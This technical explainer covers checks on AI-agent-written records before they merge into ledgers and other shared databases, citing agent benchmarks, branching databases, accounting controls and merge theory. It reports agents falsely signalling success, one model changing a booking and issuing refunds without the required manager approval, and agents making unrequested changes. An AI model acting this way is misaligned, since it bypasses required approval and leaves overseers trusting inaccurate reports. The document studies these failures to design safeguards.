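# Validating agent-generated records before they merge into shared systems of record

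## What happens when agents write separately and merge later

A system of record is the data store that an organisation treats as authoritative for certain facts. Examples include a general ledger for what a company owes, a customer database for where its customers live, and a ticketing system for which faults are still open. Employees and ordinary software write to these stores, and now AI agents do too. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, including tools that write data.

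When many agents work at once, each reads some of the data, reasons for a while and writes its own result. A proposal is a record or change that an agent has written but that is not yet part of the system of record. The merge is the step that makes proposals part of the system of record and combines them with what other agents wrote. A merge check is any test, comparison or review that a proposal must pass before it merges. Many systems leave no room for a merge check. If an agent's tool writes directly to the live database, the proposal merges as soon as the agent calls the tool, before anyone can review it.

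For example, several agents might enter supplier invoices into one ledger. Invoice 7731 is for 12 monitors at $400 each, or $4,800 in total, but only 10 arrived. The company owes $4,000, so an entry of $4,800 overstates the debt by $800. The entry looks normal because the multiplication is right, the supplier is real, and the amount matches the invoice.

### Why an error costs more after the merge

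While the $4,800 entry is a proposal, correcting it means changing one draft. Once it has merged, other agents treat it as fact. One schedules the payment, another adds 12 monitors to the asset register, and a third trims the equipment budget for the rest of the quarter. Whoever finds the mistake later also has to find each of these actions, and the money may already have left the bank. People notice a deleted production database immediately, but they may not notice that a payable is $800 too high until somebody counts the monitors.

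In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded such a chain. Their benchmark, EntCollabBench, simulates a company in which 11 agents hold separate roles and permissions across six departments. One task told the first agent to update an existing incident, INC_051. The agent passed that identifier to a lookup tool that expected a different format. When the lookup returned nothing, the agent concluded that the incident did not exist and opened a new one, INC_101. Other agents then updated a personnel case, emailed colleagues, booked a meeting and linked a help article. Each of these later steps was fine on its own, but all of them were based on the wrong incident.

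Research on agent memory, where an agent later reads back its own notes, shows how far errors can spread. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) explains that a working search tool will fetch a stored false fact along with the true ones, so one bad write keeps corrupting answers for the rest of the task. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports an experiment in which a store became 99% false without an attacker. After the starting point, the agent itself wrote every false record, in good faith, from what it had read. Banks, suppliers and stock counts eventually contradict false entries in a ledger, so for ledgers the 99% figure is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

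An error may also first become visible far from its source. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a misread table of quarterly revenue. The table looks well formed, and the error becomes apparent only when a different agent computes growth rates larger than the company's entire revenue.

### Six kinds of wrong proposal

Sorting wrong proposals by what someone would have to look at to notice the fault shows which merge checks could catch them.

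| Kind | On invoice 7731 | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | The amount field holds the words "forty-eight hundred", or the debit has no matching credit | The record itself, against the ledger's rules |
| Duplicate | One agent enters the invoice from an email, another from the supplier's website, and the ledger shows $9,600 | The other entries |
| Conflicting | One agent sets the entry to $4,800 while another sets the same entry to $4,000 | The other agent's proposal |
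| Stale | An agent reads a receiving log that lists 12 monitors; the warehouse corrects it to 10 before the agent's entry merges | The current version of what the agent read |
| Plausible but wrong | An agent copies $4,800 from the invoice and never opens the receiving log | Separate evidence of what arrived |
| Deliberately false | The supplier ships 10, bills 12 and attaches a forged delivery note for 12 | Evidence outside the supplier's control |

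The kinds overlap. For instance, a stale entry for $4,800 also looks plausible, but it counts as stale because comparing versions would be enough to catch it.

Software can easily reject malformed records if someone has written a rule to catch them. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) describes an agent that tried to turn off a user's email auto-reply but stored the text "False" where the field needed the logical value false. The tool raised no error. Programs commonly treat any non-empty text as true, so the auto-reply stayed on while the agent reported success.

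Conflicts can also go unnoticed. A common rule for shared data is that the last writer wins. *S-Bus* (2026) reports a test in which four agents wrote to one shared key under this rule and silently overwrote each other in all 20 trials. Under the same rule, the ledger ends up with $4,800 or $4,000 depending on which agent writes last.

An agent's write can be stale even if nobody else has changed the entry it is writing to. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) gives an exact test for this. The system keeps a read set for each agent, which lists every file the agent read and the version it saw. A write is valid only if all of those files are still at the versions the agent saw. Suppose an agent tries to update a ledger entry after reading version 3 of the receiving log, but the log is now at version 4. The write fails the test, even though nobody else changed the ledger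 entry.

*CoAgent* (2026) reports a measured case from cloud operations. One agent was repairing a service that ran a bad software image. A second agent, which was setting up a small trial copy of the service, read the image during the repair and copied it. Both agents did their tasks correctly, but the final state was wrong. A line-by-line merge, the kind programmers use, would have missed the error because it catches only clashing text, and the two agents had written to different places.

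A plausible but wrong record may not conflict with another record or be out of date. *ConsistencyGate* gives the example of a stored note that Alice graduated in 2015, when the source gives 2012. The false date is as relevant, novel and recent as the true one, so a filter that scores those qualities cannot tell them apart. A filter that checks whether invoice amounts are reasonable likewise cannot tell whether $4,800 is correct. A deliberately false record can look the same and be harder to catch, because its maker may have prepared the supporting documents.

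### How often agents leave records wrong

The most direct figures come from ThinkingBox-Bench, a Microsoft benchmark of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support and a consultancy's IT and HR support. In each task, an agent talks with a simulated user, follows a written policy and changes records through tools. Software then compares the final database with the expected one, and the run fails if a value is wrong, a change is missing or there is an extra change. In 30 tasks, a model also checks the final reply for a required property. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the records, and each model attempts each task 20 times.

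Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* reported its first results for 12 models. GPT-5.4 ranked first, succeeding in 65.36% of runs, and Mistral-Large-3 ranked last, with 4.66%. GPT-5.4 solved 91.12% of the tasks at least once but only 25.25% of them every time. The other models were GPT-5.2, o3-pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-9B.

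Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, extended the comparison to 18 models, adding Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-27B and MiniMax-M2.5. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* then added Claude Opus 5.5, which now leads:

| Model | Runs passed | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.16% | 241 (47.53%) |
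| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 (47.53%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 (25.25%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 82 (16.17%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 (45.56%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 (13.41%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 38 (7.50%) |

The last column matters more for agents that write without supervision. It counts the tasks a model got right every time, whereas the paper estimates repeated success from each task's pass rate, which gives GPT-5.4 a higher figure of 30.62%. GPT-6 Astra passes fewer runs than GPT-5.4 but gets nearly twice as many tasks right every time. It also failed 147 tasks on all 20 attempts, so a retry is unlikely to help with those.

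Some agents fail by changing nothing, so a failed run does not always mean a wrong write. Microsoft gave each failed run in the first results one main label. On average across the models, 77.5% of failed runs involved a tool error or an empty lookup from which the agent did not recover, and 12.1% made a wrong change through a tool call that succeeded. Another 7.9% ended in a poor or premature answer, and 2.5% never attempted the required change. The wrong-change share averages 10.3% in the later paper, with 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 1.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.8% for o3-pro.

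These shares probably understate the problem because Li and colleagues assign the labels in a fixed order, with tool errors first. A run that hit an unrecovered tool error and also wrote a wrong value counts only as a tool error. They also examined the databases left by 79,853 failed runs from 12 models. In 43.30% of those runs the agent had made a change that nobody asked for, and in 25.36% a required change was missing. A field held the wrong value in 77.61%, but that can include fields the agent should have updated and didn't, so the share of failed runs that put bad data into the database is at least 43.30%.

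In one hotel task, for example, a traveller wants to swap a suite for a deluxe room on a $1,450 booking, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without that approval, refunded money, marked the ticket solved and told the traveller it was done.

The agent's own report is little help in spotting these cases. Li and colleagues found that 67.24% of failed runs included at least one call to a tool that changes data, had no error in the last tool response, and ended with a message that signalled completion. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion were false reports of success.

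The agents in ThinkingBox-Bench wrote directly to their databases, so the results describe the changes a merge check would receive, before it rejected any. The tasks are also synthetic, and each accepts exactly one final state.

Agents do much better on easier work. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on 690 office tasks involving email, calendars, customer records, project boards and website analytics. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the tasks and caused harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, in 1.9%. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 all completed more than 94%. In 2024, the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 43% and caused harmful side effects in 26%. The sandbox is simpler than a real workplace, and its tasks have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen the answers in training. Even at face value, a 1.9% rate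 would mean harmful side effects in 19 of every thousand tasks, which is a lot for a ledger.

### Valid values with the wrong meaning

Two more benchmarks show what kinds of wrong writes agents make. OfficePrism has 420 Chinese-language tasks, each limited to one business function such as finance or procurement. Liu and colleagues tested 14 models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, in 124 combinations of model, agent software and tool interface. Pass rates ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, and Kimi K3 had the highest. They then examined the 101 failures of one of the strongest combinations. Of its database errors, 60% were a wrong record or a wrong value, 28% were missing writes, and 11% were redundant or duplicate writes.

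In one case the agent had to file an alert naming employees whose contracts would expire before 31 December 2025. It found the right people and dates but treated 29 October 2025 as later than 31 December, so it filed a valid ticket that left out an employee.

EntCollabBench, which gives agents separate roles, produces more errors of meaning. Yu and colleagues tested 12 models on 300 tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best at 62.00%, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 57.33%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 52.67%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 47.67% and GPT-5.4 at 42.33%. The other seven were smaller Gemini, GPT and Qwen models, MiniMax-M2.7 and MiMo-V2-Flash. One task asked for a help article to be linked to an incident as "applied", meaning that it had solved the problem. The agent used the wrong parameter name, so the system fell back on its default and recorded the link as "suggested". In other cases, a software fault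 was filed under general enquiries, and a task that should have been "ready" stayed a "draft". The fields allow all of these values. On invoice 7731, the equivalent error would be marking the delivery "complete" when the right choice from the same menu was "partial".

### What databases, accounting and version control contribute

Database engineering, accounting and programming have already solved parts of this problem. Databases keep simultaneous writers from damaging each other's work through transactions that apply completely or not at all, version numbers that reveal outdated reads, and constraints that enforce invariants, the conditions that must always hold, such as debits equalling credits. Agents need all of these protections because, as *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out, agents that share a store inherit the classical anomalies of replicated data. But a database constraint cannot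 verify that 12 monitors arrived. Accountants check this by matching the invoice against the purchase order and the receiving report. They also have one person enter a payment and another approve it, and they reconcile the ledger, which means comparing it with another account of the same facts, such as a bank statement, and explaining every difference. Version control, the software programmers use to track and combine changes to code, supplies the working routine: each contributor works on a separate branch, reviewers see the exact difference, tests run before the merge, and a later commit can undo it.

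## Keeping proposed records apart and deciding who may commit them

A merge check can only stop a proposal that has not yet reached the ledger. An agent therefore needs a separate place to write, and a different person or system must control whether its work moves into the ledger.

### Staging tables and open transactions

The simplest place to keep proposed records is a staging table, a separate table that agents write to and that no report or payment run reads. A common shortcut is to keep proposals in the ledger and mark each row "pending" or "approved", but this is riskier because every query on the ledger then has to exclude the pending rows. If the author of a cash forecast forgot that filter, the forecast would count the $4,800 on invoice 7731 as money owed.

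DoltHub's *Agentic Systems Need Version Control* argues against both. Its objection is that all agents write their drafts into the same table, so real isolation would require a separate table for every run. DoltHub sells a database with branches, and the objection is weaker than it sounds because ordinary databases can restrict each agent to its own rows. A more awkward problem is that an agent's drafts are missing from the tables it reads. If an agent drafts the $4,800 entry and then looks up the supplier's balance, it gets the old figure unless someone has written a query that combines the staged and live rows. This hardly matters for a single invoice, but it does for a month-end close with hundreds of dependent adjustments.

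An open database transaction avoids that problem, because only the agent can see its uncommitted writes. But databases are designed for short transactions. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) points out that a long one forces the database to keep old row versions it would otherwise clear away. An open transaction also leaves no lasting, named draft for a reviewer to open, and its writes are lost if the connection drops.

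### How copy-on-write branching works

A branch gives each agent what looks like a private copy of the whole database. Making a real copy for every proposal would be slow and expensive, so branching databases use copy-on-write, which shares all data until someone changes it. On invoice 7731 it works like this:

1. The agent opens a branch. The database notes where the branch starts and copies no ledger data.
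2. The agent reads the supplier's balance. The branch has no changes yet, so the database fetches the shared data.
3. The agent adds the $4,800 entry. The database copies the small piece of storage that the entry touches and changes the copy. The main ledger still uses the original.
4. The agent reads the balance again and gets a figure that includes the $4,800. Anyone reading the main ledger gets the old balance.
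5. Software compares the branch with the main ledger and lists one added entry. After the merge checks, it merges the branch or deletes it.

Products differ in what they copy. Xata and TigerData copy blocks of storage underneath the database. Dolt, DoltHub's database, stores its tables in a tree whose nodes each have a fingerprint computed from their contents. Dolt copies only the nodes on the path to a changed row, and it can skip nodes with matching fingerprints when it compares two branches. Neon, a cloud version of PostgreSQL, keeps a log of all changes. A branch starts as a marker in that log, and when an agent reads data from the branch, Neon rebuilds that data from the log.

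For merge checks, a database's ability to compare and merge branches matters more than its speed. Ang and colleagues found that Dolt can do both, while Neon can do neither. A company using Neon therefore has to write its own software to work out what an agent changed and repeat those changes on the main ledger.

### Where branching databases reach their limits

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. That is 2.5 times as many rollbacks per branch, which is consistent with agents trying several versions and discarding most of them. These are ratios without counts, so they are little help in estimating the load any one company should expect.

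BranchBench tests how much branching current databases can take. It runs five workloads, each for up to two hours, and no system finished all five. Neon and Dolt, the two that the researchers examined most closely, got this far:

| Workload | Steps | Neon completed | Dolt completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a failure | 10 | All | All |
| Software development | 100 | 25 | All |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | All |
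| Tree search over possible plans | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

Neon gives each live branch its own computing instance, which keeps queries fast, but its cloud service allowed only 20 live branches at once. Dolt runs all its branches on one server. It created branches about 25 times faster than Neon, but its reads slowed as branches and changes accumulated. In the worst case, they took about 4,000 times as long as Neon's. In the simulation, Dolt became so slow that it did not shut down cleanly at the time limit, which left the researchers without a count for it. TigerData finished only the failure workload. Xata's team cut off the researchers' access during the experiments.

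Entering invoices is much lighter work than searching a tree of 1,000 plans. Using one branch per invoice, with a few changes on each, looks more like the failure workload, which most of the systems handled. The 20-branch limit could still hold up a company with more than 20 agents working at once. BranchBench also tests each database with a single task and no other users, so it does not measure what happens when separate agents compete for the same server.

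Dolt also kept the history of deleted branches, which took up 63.6 MB in the failure workload, while Neon freed the space. An accounting department that may have to explain why it rejected a proposal might find that history worth the extra storage.

### Changes that no branch can hold

*CoAgent* raises the more basic objection that much of what agents change cannot be copied. A running server cluster or another company's service exists only once, and an agent often has to make a change there and see the result before it can continue. CoAgent therefore lets agents write to the live system and gives each tool a way to undo its writes. For instance, a tool saves a database's contents before deleting it. A write that cannot be undone waits until every agent earlier in a fixed order has finished.

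The paper goes too far when it includes production databases among the things that nobody can fork, since Neon and Dolt both support database branching. It is right about payments and emails, though, because copying a ledger does not copy the bank account. Undoing a write is also a poor substitute for checking it first, because other agents can act on the $4,800 before the write is undone.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools. File changes go to a private copy, and payments, messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. Before anything takes effect, the software checks the task as a whole, including what the agent read, what it derived from that and what it wants to send. This can expose problems that aren't visible in any single step. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a password, summarise the log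 and post the summary to a chat channel, leaking the password even though each step is routine.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action. Without protection, the agent carried out the action in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. When every approval request was granted, the average task took 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.6.

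These workflows involved leaked secrets, writes to sensitive files and mass deletions. Paying $4,800 to a real supplier breaks none of the rules against these, so an outbox would give another check time to find the error but would not find it itself. An outbox also works only when the agent can carry on without a reply. A payment can usually wait until the evening, but an agent that needs the bank's confirmation number for its next step cannot continue while the payment is held, and CoAgent's objection holds in that case.

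### Branching several stores at once

A single task often changes several stores. The agent that enters invoice 7731 in the ledger may also save a scan in a file store and add it to a search index. If each store merges separately, another agent can find the ledger entry before the scan exists. *Chronos* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a layer that runs on top of existing databases and gives them a shared branch.

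Chronos gives each branch a range of whole numbers and a read point *f*. Each stored version of a record also has a range, from *low* to *high*. A branch can read the version if *low* ≤ *f* < *high*, unless the version marks a deletion.

Suppose the main ledger already holds the $4,800 entry with the range 1 to 100, and an agent opens a branch to correct it. The branch gets the range 2 to 50 and is read at 2, while the main ledger's read point moves to 50. Chronos copies no records when it opens the branch. When the agent changes the amount to $4,000, Chronos gives the new version the range 2 to 50 and leaves the old version with the ranges 1 to 2 and 50 to 100. Reads on the branch now return $4,000, while reads on the main ledger still return $4,800.

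To merge, Chronos writes the $4,000 version with the range 51 to 100, which is not visible at the main ledger's current read point of 50. It writes the task's other changes to the other stores in the same way. Once every store confirms that its changes are on disk, Chronos moves the main read point from 50 to 52, and all the changes become visible together.

In one test, 32 agents each merged a report, its database record and its search entry into a shared branch. Chronos took 378 seconds and never exposed a half-finished merge. Running the agents one at a time was equally safe but took 6,876 seconds. When the agents merged into each store without coordination, only 10 of the 32 runs finished without a violation. Chronos also completed all five BranchBench workloads.

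Chronos slows ordinary database work by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.75. A bigger drawback for a ledger is that it cannot enforce integrity constraints inside the underlying databases, so the company has to enforce rules such as "every payable belongs to a known supplier" elsewhere. Every query also has to go through Chronos, so it cannot be used with the supplier's bank.

### What a proposal should carry

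Wherever a proposal waits, later checks need more than the new ledger entry. Here is a fuller record of the wrong entry for invoice 7731:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Record what the company owes on invoice 7731 |
| Intended change | Debit equipment $4,800, credit accounts payable $4,800; the ledger should hold no earlier entry for this invoice |
| Read set | Invoice 7731, version 1; purchase order 5520, version 2; supplier record 218, version 12 |
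| Source documents | Scans of the invoice and purchase order, with a fingerprint of each file |
| Key against double application | Supplier 218, invoice 7731, first entry |
| Held effects | Payment of $4,800 to supplier 218, not released |
| Agent and model | Agent AP-04, the exact model version, and version 31 of its instructions |
| Authority | May propose payables up to $10,000; may not post them |

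This proposal's read set does not include the receiving log, so a check can send the proposal back without knowing how many monitors arrived. The version numbers let the merge software detect a stale proposal. Neither check works if the agent fills in the read set from memory, because it may list a document it never opened. Cordon instead builds its record of what the agent read from the tool calls as they happen.

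The key prevents duplicate entries. CoAgent distinguishes writes that are safe to repeat, such as setting a field to $4,800, from writes that add something each time. If an agent loses its connection after adding a payable and tries again, the ledger may end up with two. Merge software can prevent this by storing each key and rejecting any later write that uses it. The key should come from the invoice rather than from the agent's run. Then, if one agent enters an invoice from an email and another enters it from the supplier's website, both will produce the same key and only one entry will merge. A correction needs a new key so that it isn't rejected as a duplicate.

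If someone later finds a batch of errors, a record of the model version helps them find what else the same model wrote. COSO, a private body funded by five accounting and auditing associations, publishes a framework for internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends that companies log prompts, outputs, model versions and settings wherever generative AI affects something significant.

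### Clark and Wilson's rules for changing records

In 1987 the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson published *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military security at the time dealt mainly with who could read secrets. Clark and Wilson asked how businesses control who can change a record and built a model from accounting practice.

In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change the ledger only through approved programs, which carry out well-formed transactions. Each transaction takes the ledger from one valid state to another and logs enough to reconstruct what happened. For example, a posting program always writes a credit to match the debit. Data from outside remains untrusted until an approved program accepts or rejects it.

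Verification procedures test whether the data are valid at a given moment. As the University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains, a company's data describe things that physically exist, so someone can check the data by counting the stock or the money. A well-formed transaction can post $4,800 for 10 monitors even if that figure is wrong, and only a count would reveal the error.

The model's other main requirement is separation of duty. The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and whoever certifies a program may not run it. In Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase, different people approve the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment, so the records should match reality unless those people conspire.

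The model applies quite directly to agents. An agent's proposal is untrusted input, and the merge software is the approved program. The agent's login lets it write to a branch or staging table, but only the merge software can write to the ledger.

### Segregation of duties when agents do the work

Accountants call the same principle segregation of duties. A warehouse clerk who counted 10 monitors has no reason to record 12 just to match the supplier's invoice. A company that lets one agent handle orders, receipts and payables loses that protection. The agent could fill in a missing receipt from the invoice, and anyone who later compared the two would find that they matched.

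COSO's guidance applies the principle to AI by separating the people who can configure a system from those who approve or review its outputs. It tells companies to treat those outputs as claims that need evidence. In one of its examples, an AI agent reconciles accounts and posts a match automatically only if its confidence is above a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. Several parties must approve a change to the threshold, and a sample of new postings is checked afterward.

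That arrangement limits who can loosen the rules, but the threshold is only as reliable as the documents the agent checks. The invoice and purchase order for the monitors both list 12 units at $400, so an agent that compares only those two could wrongly post $4,800 with high confidence.

COSO also asks whether management relies on the AI. If AI matches entries to documents and a manager approves them from the AI's output alone, the company is relying on it. By that standard, the manager's signature does not make the approval independent of the agent. The company then needs stronger evidence that the AI works, including records of the model version and of how the company chose its samples. If the manager repeats the matching on all or some of the entries, COSO does not count this as reliance.

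COSO's guidance is not law. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, is still gathering views on how to update its standards for AI. CalCPA, California's association of accountants, reports that the board asked for public comment in 2026 and that older standards still govern most AI tools used in audits.

### Whether two agents running the same model count as two parties

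Segregation of duties works between people because one person is unlikely to make the same mistake as the other, and a fraud needs both of them to take part. Both protections are weaker when two agents run the same model. Given the same invoice and similar instructions, the agents are likely to misread it in the same way, and a hidden instruction in the document that fools one may well fool the other, without any collusion between them.

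Separate agents are still useful if they have separate permissions. An agent without permission to post cannot post, even if a document it reads contains instructions to do so. The access controls provide this protection, so it would work just as well with two copies of one model. But if both agents share a login, the protection is lost and the log no longer shows which of them acted.

Two copies of one model should not count as two parties when judging whether a record is true. COSO suggests comparing outputs across independent models, which is better, although different models also share some errors. Giving the second agent different evidence may help more than using a different model. An agent given the receiving log but not the first agent's draft can report 10 monitors even if both agents run the same model. But a different model given only the invoice and the draft will probably approve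 $4,800 too.

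## Merging records that conflict

Branches keep agents' proposals apart, but software eventually has to combine them. Some merge methods keep only the last write, while others apply the company's own rules. To see the difference, suppose a company has an unspent $10,000 budget for orders from one supplier. Starting from the same data, one agent adds a $6,000 order and another adds a $5,000 order. Each order fits the budget, but together they total $11,000.

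### Last writer wins

The last-writer-wins rule attaches a timestamp to every write. When two writes set the same field, the merge keeps the later one. All copies of the data become identical once they have exchanged their writes. *The Dangers of Replication and a Solution* (Gray, Helland and colleagues, 1996) calls this property convergence and points out that a database can converge and still lose updates.

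Suppose the company tracks spending against the budget as a running total. The first agent changes the total from $0 to $6,000, and a moment later the second changes it from $0 to $5,000. The merged total is $5,000, although the supplier has orders for $11,000. A budget check that reads the total will pass, and the next agent will find $5,000 still available.

One fix is to record the change instead of the result. Gray and colleagues give the example of "Debit the account by $50" in place of "change account from $200 to $150". If the agents write "add $6,000" and "add $5,000", the total is correctly recorded as $11,000 in either order, though it is still over budget.

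Last-writer-wins also discards evidence. If two agents enter different amounts for invoice 7731, their disagreement may be the only sign that something is wrong. A timestamp can't show which agent looked at the receiving log.

### Three-way merge

Version control normally compares three versions of the data: the two changed copies and the common ancestor from which both started. For each field, the merge follows these rules:

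- If only one copy changed the field, it takes that change.
- If both copies made the same change, it takes the change once.
- If the copies made different changes, it reports a conflict and leaves the choice to a person or another program.

If one branch changes a running total from $0 to $6,000 and another changes it from $0 to $5,000, the merge treats this as a conflict, so neither update is lost unnoticed. But if each agent adds its order as a new row, the merge accepts both rows and the company overspends. Some databases have the same problem with ordinary transactions. *Zeta-Lite* (Zhang, 2026) describes a branching database that runs in a web browser and can store an agent's memory. Before committing a transaction, the database checks whether another transaction has changed the same row, so two orders in separate rows pass the check.

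The second rule can also produce wrong amounts. If both orders were for $5,000, each agent would change the total from $0 to $5,000, and the merge would keep $5,000 when the correct total is $10,000. If two agents both copy the wrong amount, $4,800, from invoice 7731 into the same entry, a three-way merge accepts it without a conflict because it only detects disagreement.

### Conflict-free replicated data types

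A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, is a data structure with a merge function that never reports a conflict. Copies that exchange their changes reach the same result regardless of the order or grouping of those changes, even if they receive the same change twice.

The simplest example is a set of orders. If one copy holds the first order and another holds the second, their merge holds both. A running total takes slightly more work. Each copy stores a separate subtotal for each agent, and the merge takes the larger value of each subtotal:

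1. The first agent's copy holds (6,000, 0).
2. The second agent's copy holds (0, 5,000).
3. The merge takes the larger value in each position, which gives (6,000, 5,000).
4. Every copy adds these up and gets $11,000.

The merge has kept both orders, and every copy shows that the company is $1,000 over budget. This is better than the false $5,000 total, but the merge function does not enforce the limit.

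*CodeCRDT* (2025) reports a similar result for agents that edit the same program through a CRDT. Their edits never failed to merge as text. But when the researchers inspected 60 of 600 runs by hand, they found conflicts of meaning, such as duplicate declarations, at a rate of roughly 5–10%. The paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average to 5–10%, so the estimate is rough at best.

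### Bayou's checks and merge procedures

Bayou was a storage system that researchers at Xerox built in the 1990s for laptops that were often offline. It let each write carry its own test for a conflict and its own instructions for resolving one. The second agent's order might look like this:

| Part of the write | Content |
|---|---|
| Update | Add an order for $5,000 |
| Dependency check | Do existing orders from this supplier come to $5,000 or less? Expected answer: yes |
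| Merge procedure | If at least $3,000 of the budget remains, cut the order to fit; otherwise, log the conflict for a person |

If the $6,000 order is already in the database, the check fails and the merge procedure cuts the second order to $4,000. If another agent has ordered only $2,000 of goods, the check passes, even though the total has changed since the agent read it. Bayou's designers used the example of moving $100 out of an account that held $150. The transfer can run as long as the account holds at least $100, even if the balance is no longer $150.

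Bayou's servers exchanged writes whenever they could connect. If an earlier write arrived late, a server undid the later ones and reran them after it. The primary server decided the final order. Merge procedures could not read the clock or anything else that differed between servers, so servers with the same writes ended up with the same data.

The drawback is that a result can change until the primary commits it. The second agent might see its $5,000 order accepted at noon, email the supplier, and then see the order cut to $4,000 an hour later. The results also depend on the quality of the checks, and an agent that writes its own check could leave out the budget. A merge procedure also couldn't safely call an AI model to decide what to do, because the model might answer differently on each server. The primary would have to call the model once and send its answer to the other servers.

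### Re-running proposals at the centre

Gray and colleagues proposed a scheme called two-tier replication, in which only a central database can make a change final. Applied to agents, it works as follows:

1. An agent runs a transaction on its own copy and gets a tentative result.
2. It sends the central database the transaction, its inputs and an acceptance criterion, which is a test that the final result must pass.
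3. The central database runs the transaction again on current data.
4. If the result passes, the database commits it and sends the new values to every copy. If not, it cancels the transaction and tells the agent why.
5. The agent replaces its tentative values with the central ones.

The paper's sample criteria include a bank balance that must not go negative and a price that must not exceed the original quote. Here the criterion is that total orders must not exceed $10,000. The central database accepts the $6,000 order but rejects the next one, which would bring the total to $11,000. This keeps spending within budget, and the rejection signals to the second agent that it must revise its order.

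If the $5,000 order arrives first, it goes through and the $6,000 order fails, even if the company needed the larger order more. Re-running a transaction also repeats the write but not the agent's reasoning behind it. If the agent chose $5,000 based on an outdated price list, the central database will re-run the order with the same $5,000.

Gray and colleagues also modelled what happens when any copy can update any record. In a system whose copies stay connected, Gray and colleagues found that ten times the nodes and traffic leads to a thousand times as many deadlocks or reconciliations. Agents on separate branches more closely resemble the paper's disconnected laptops, for which the model gives:

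conflicts per hour ≈ *D* × (*T* × *A* × *N*)² ÷ *S*

Here *D* is the number of hours between merges, *T* is the number of transactions each agent runs per hour, *A* is the number of records each transaction updates, *N* is the number of agents and *S* is the number of records. Suppose 10 agents each run 20 transactions an hour, update two records per transaction and merge hourly into a database of a million records. The formula predicts 0.16 conflicts an hour, or about one every six hours. With 100 agents, it predicts 16 an hour. Merging every half hour would halve either figure.

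In the model, updates fall evenly across all records, but agents that share a few suppliers and budgets will collide more often. Many of these collisions are harmless if the agents write "add $50" instead of a new total, because additions give the same result in any order.

### Which rules survive a merge

*Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) shows when separate copies of a database can accept writes without coordinating and still obey a rule after they merge. The paper calls this condition invariant confluence.

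Let *I*(*D*) be true when database state *D* satisfies the invariant *I*. Let *T* be the set of transactions that agents may run, and let *D*₁ ⊔ *D*₂ be the merge of two states. A state is reachable if transactions and merges can produce it from a valid starting state without passing through an invalid one. Then *T* is invariant confluent with respect to *I* if:

for all reachable states *D*₁ and *D*₂ with a common ancestor, *I*(*D*₁ ⊔ *D*₂) is true.

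Bailis and colleagues proved that copies of a database can enforce a rule without coordinating if and only if merging two valid branches of the database always gives a valid result. If this condition holds, each copy can check its own transactions and merge with the others later without breaking the rule. If it fails, no system can keep every copy valid, let each copy process transactions without waiting for the others, and eventually bring the copies into agreement. For example, two copies that have lost contact might each accept a transaction that looks valid locally, but merging the copies when contact returns breaks the rule.

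Merging two valid branches preserves the rule that every entry must balance, as long as the merge keeps each entry whole. Any unbalanced entry in the merged ledger would have come from one of the branches, which would already have been invalid. If the merge applied last-writer-wins to each line separately, it could combine one agent's debit with another agent's credit.

Unique identifiers are safe to merge only if agents can't choose the same one. If two agents each create order 5 on their own branches, the merged data will have two orders with that number. Giving each agent its own range, such as 1 to 999 and 1,000 to 1,999, prevents this. An unbroken sequence is harder because the next number depends on how many records everyone else has created. Bailis and colleagues handled this by giving each new order a temporary identifier and assigning its real number at commit. Agents could do the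 same with voucher numbers.

Merging can break the spending limit. Let *D*₁ contain only the $6,000 order and *D*₂ only the $5,000 order. Both states are valid and come from the same empty budget, but *D*₁ ⊔ *D*₂ contains $11,000 of orders. A more capable agent would not solve this, because an agent that doesn't know about the other order has no reason to withhold its own. Two-tier replication can enforce the limit because the central database checks the orders one at a time.

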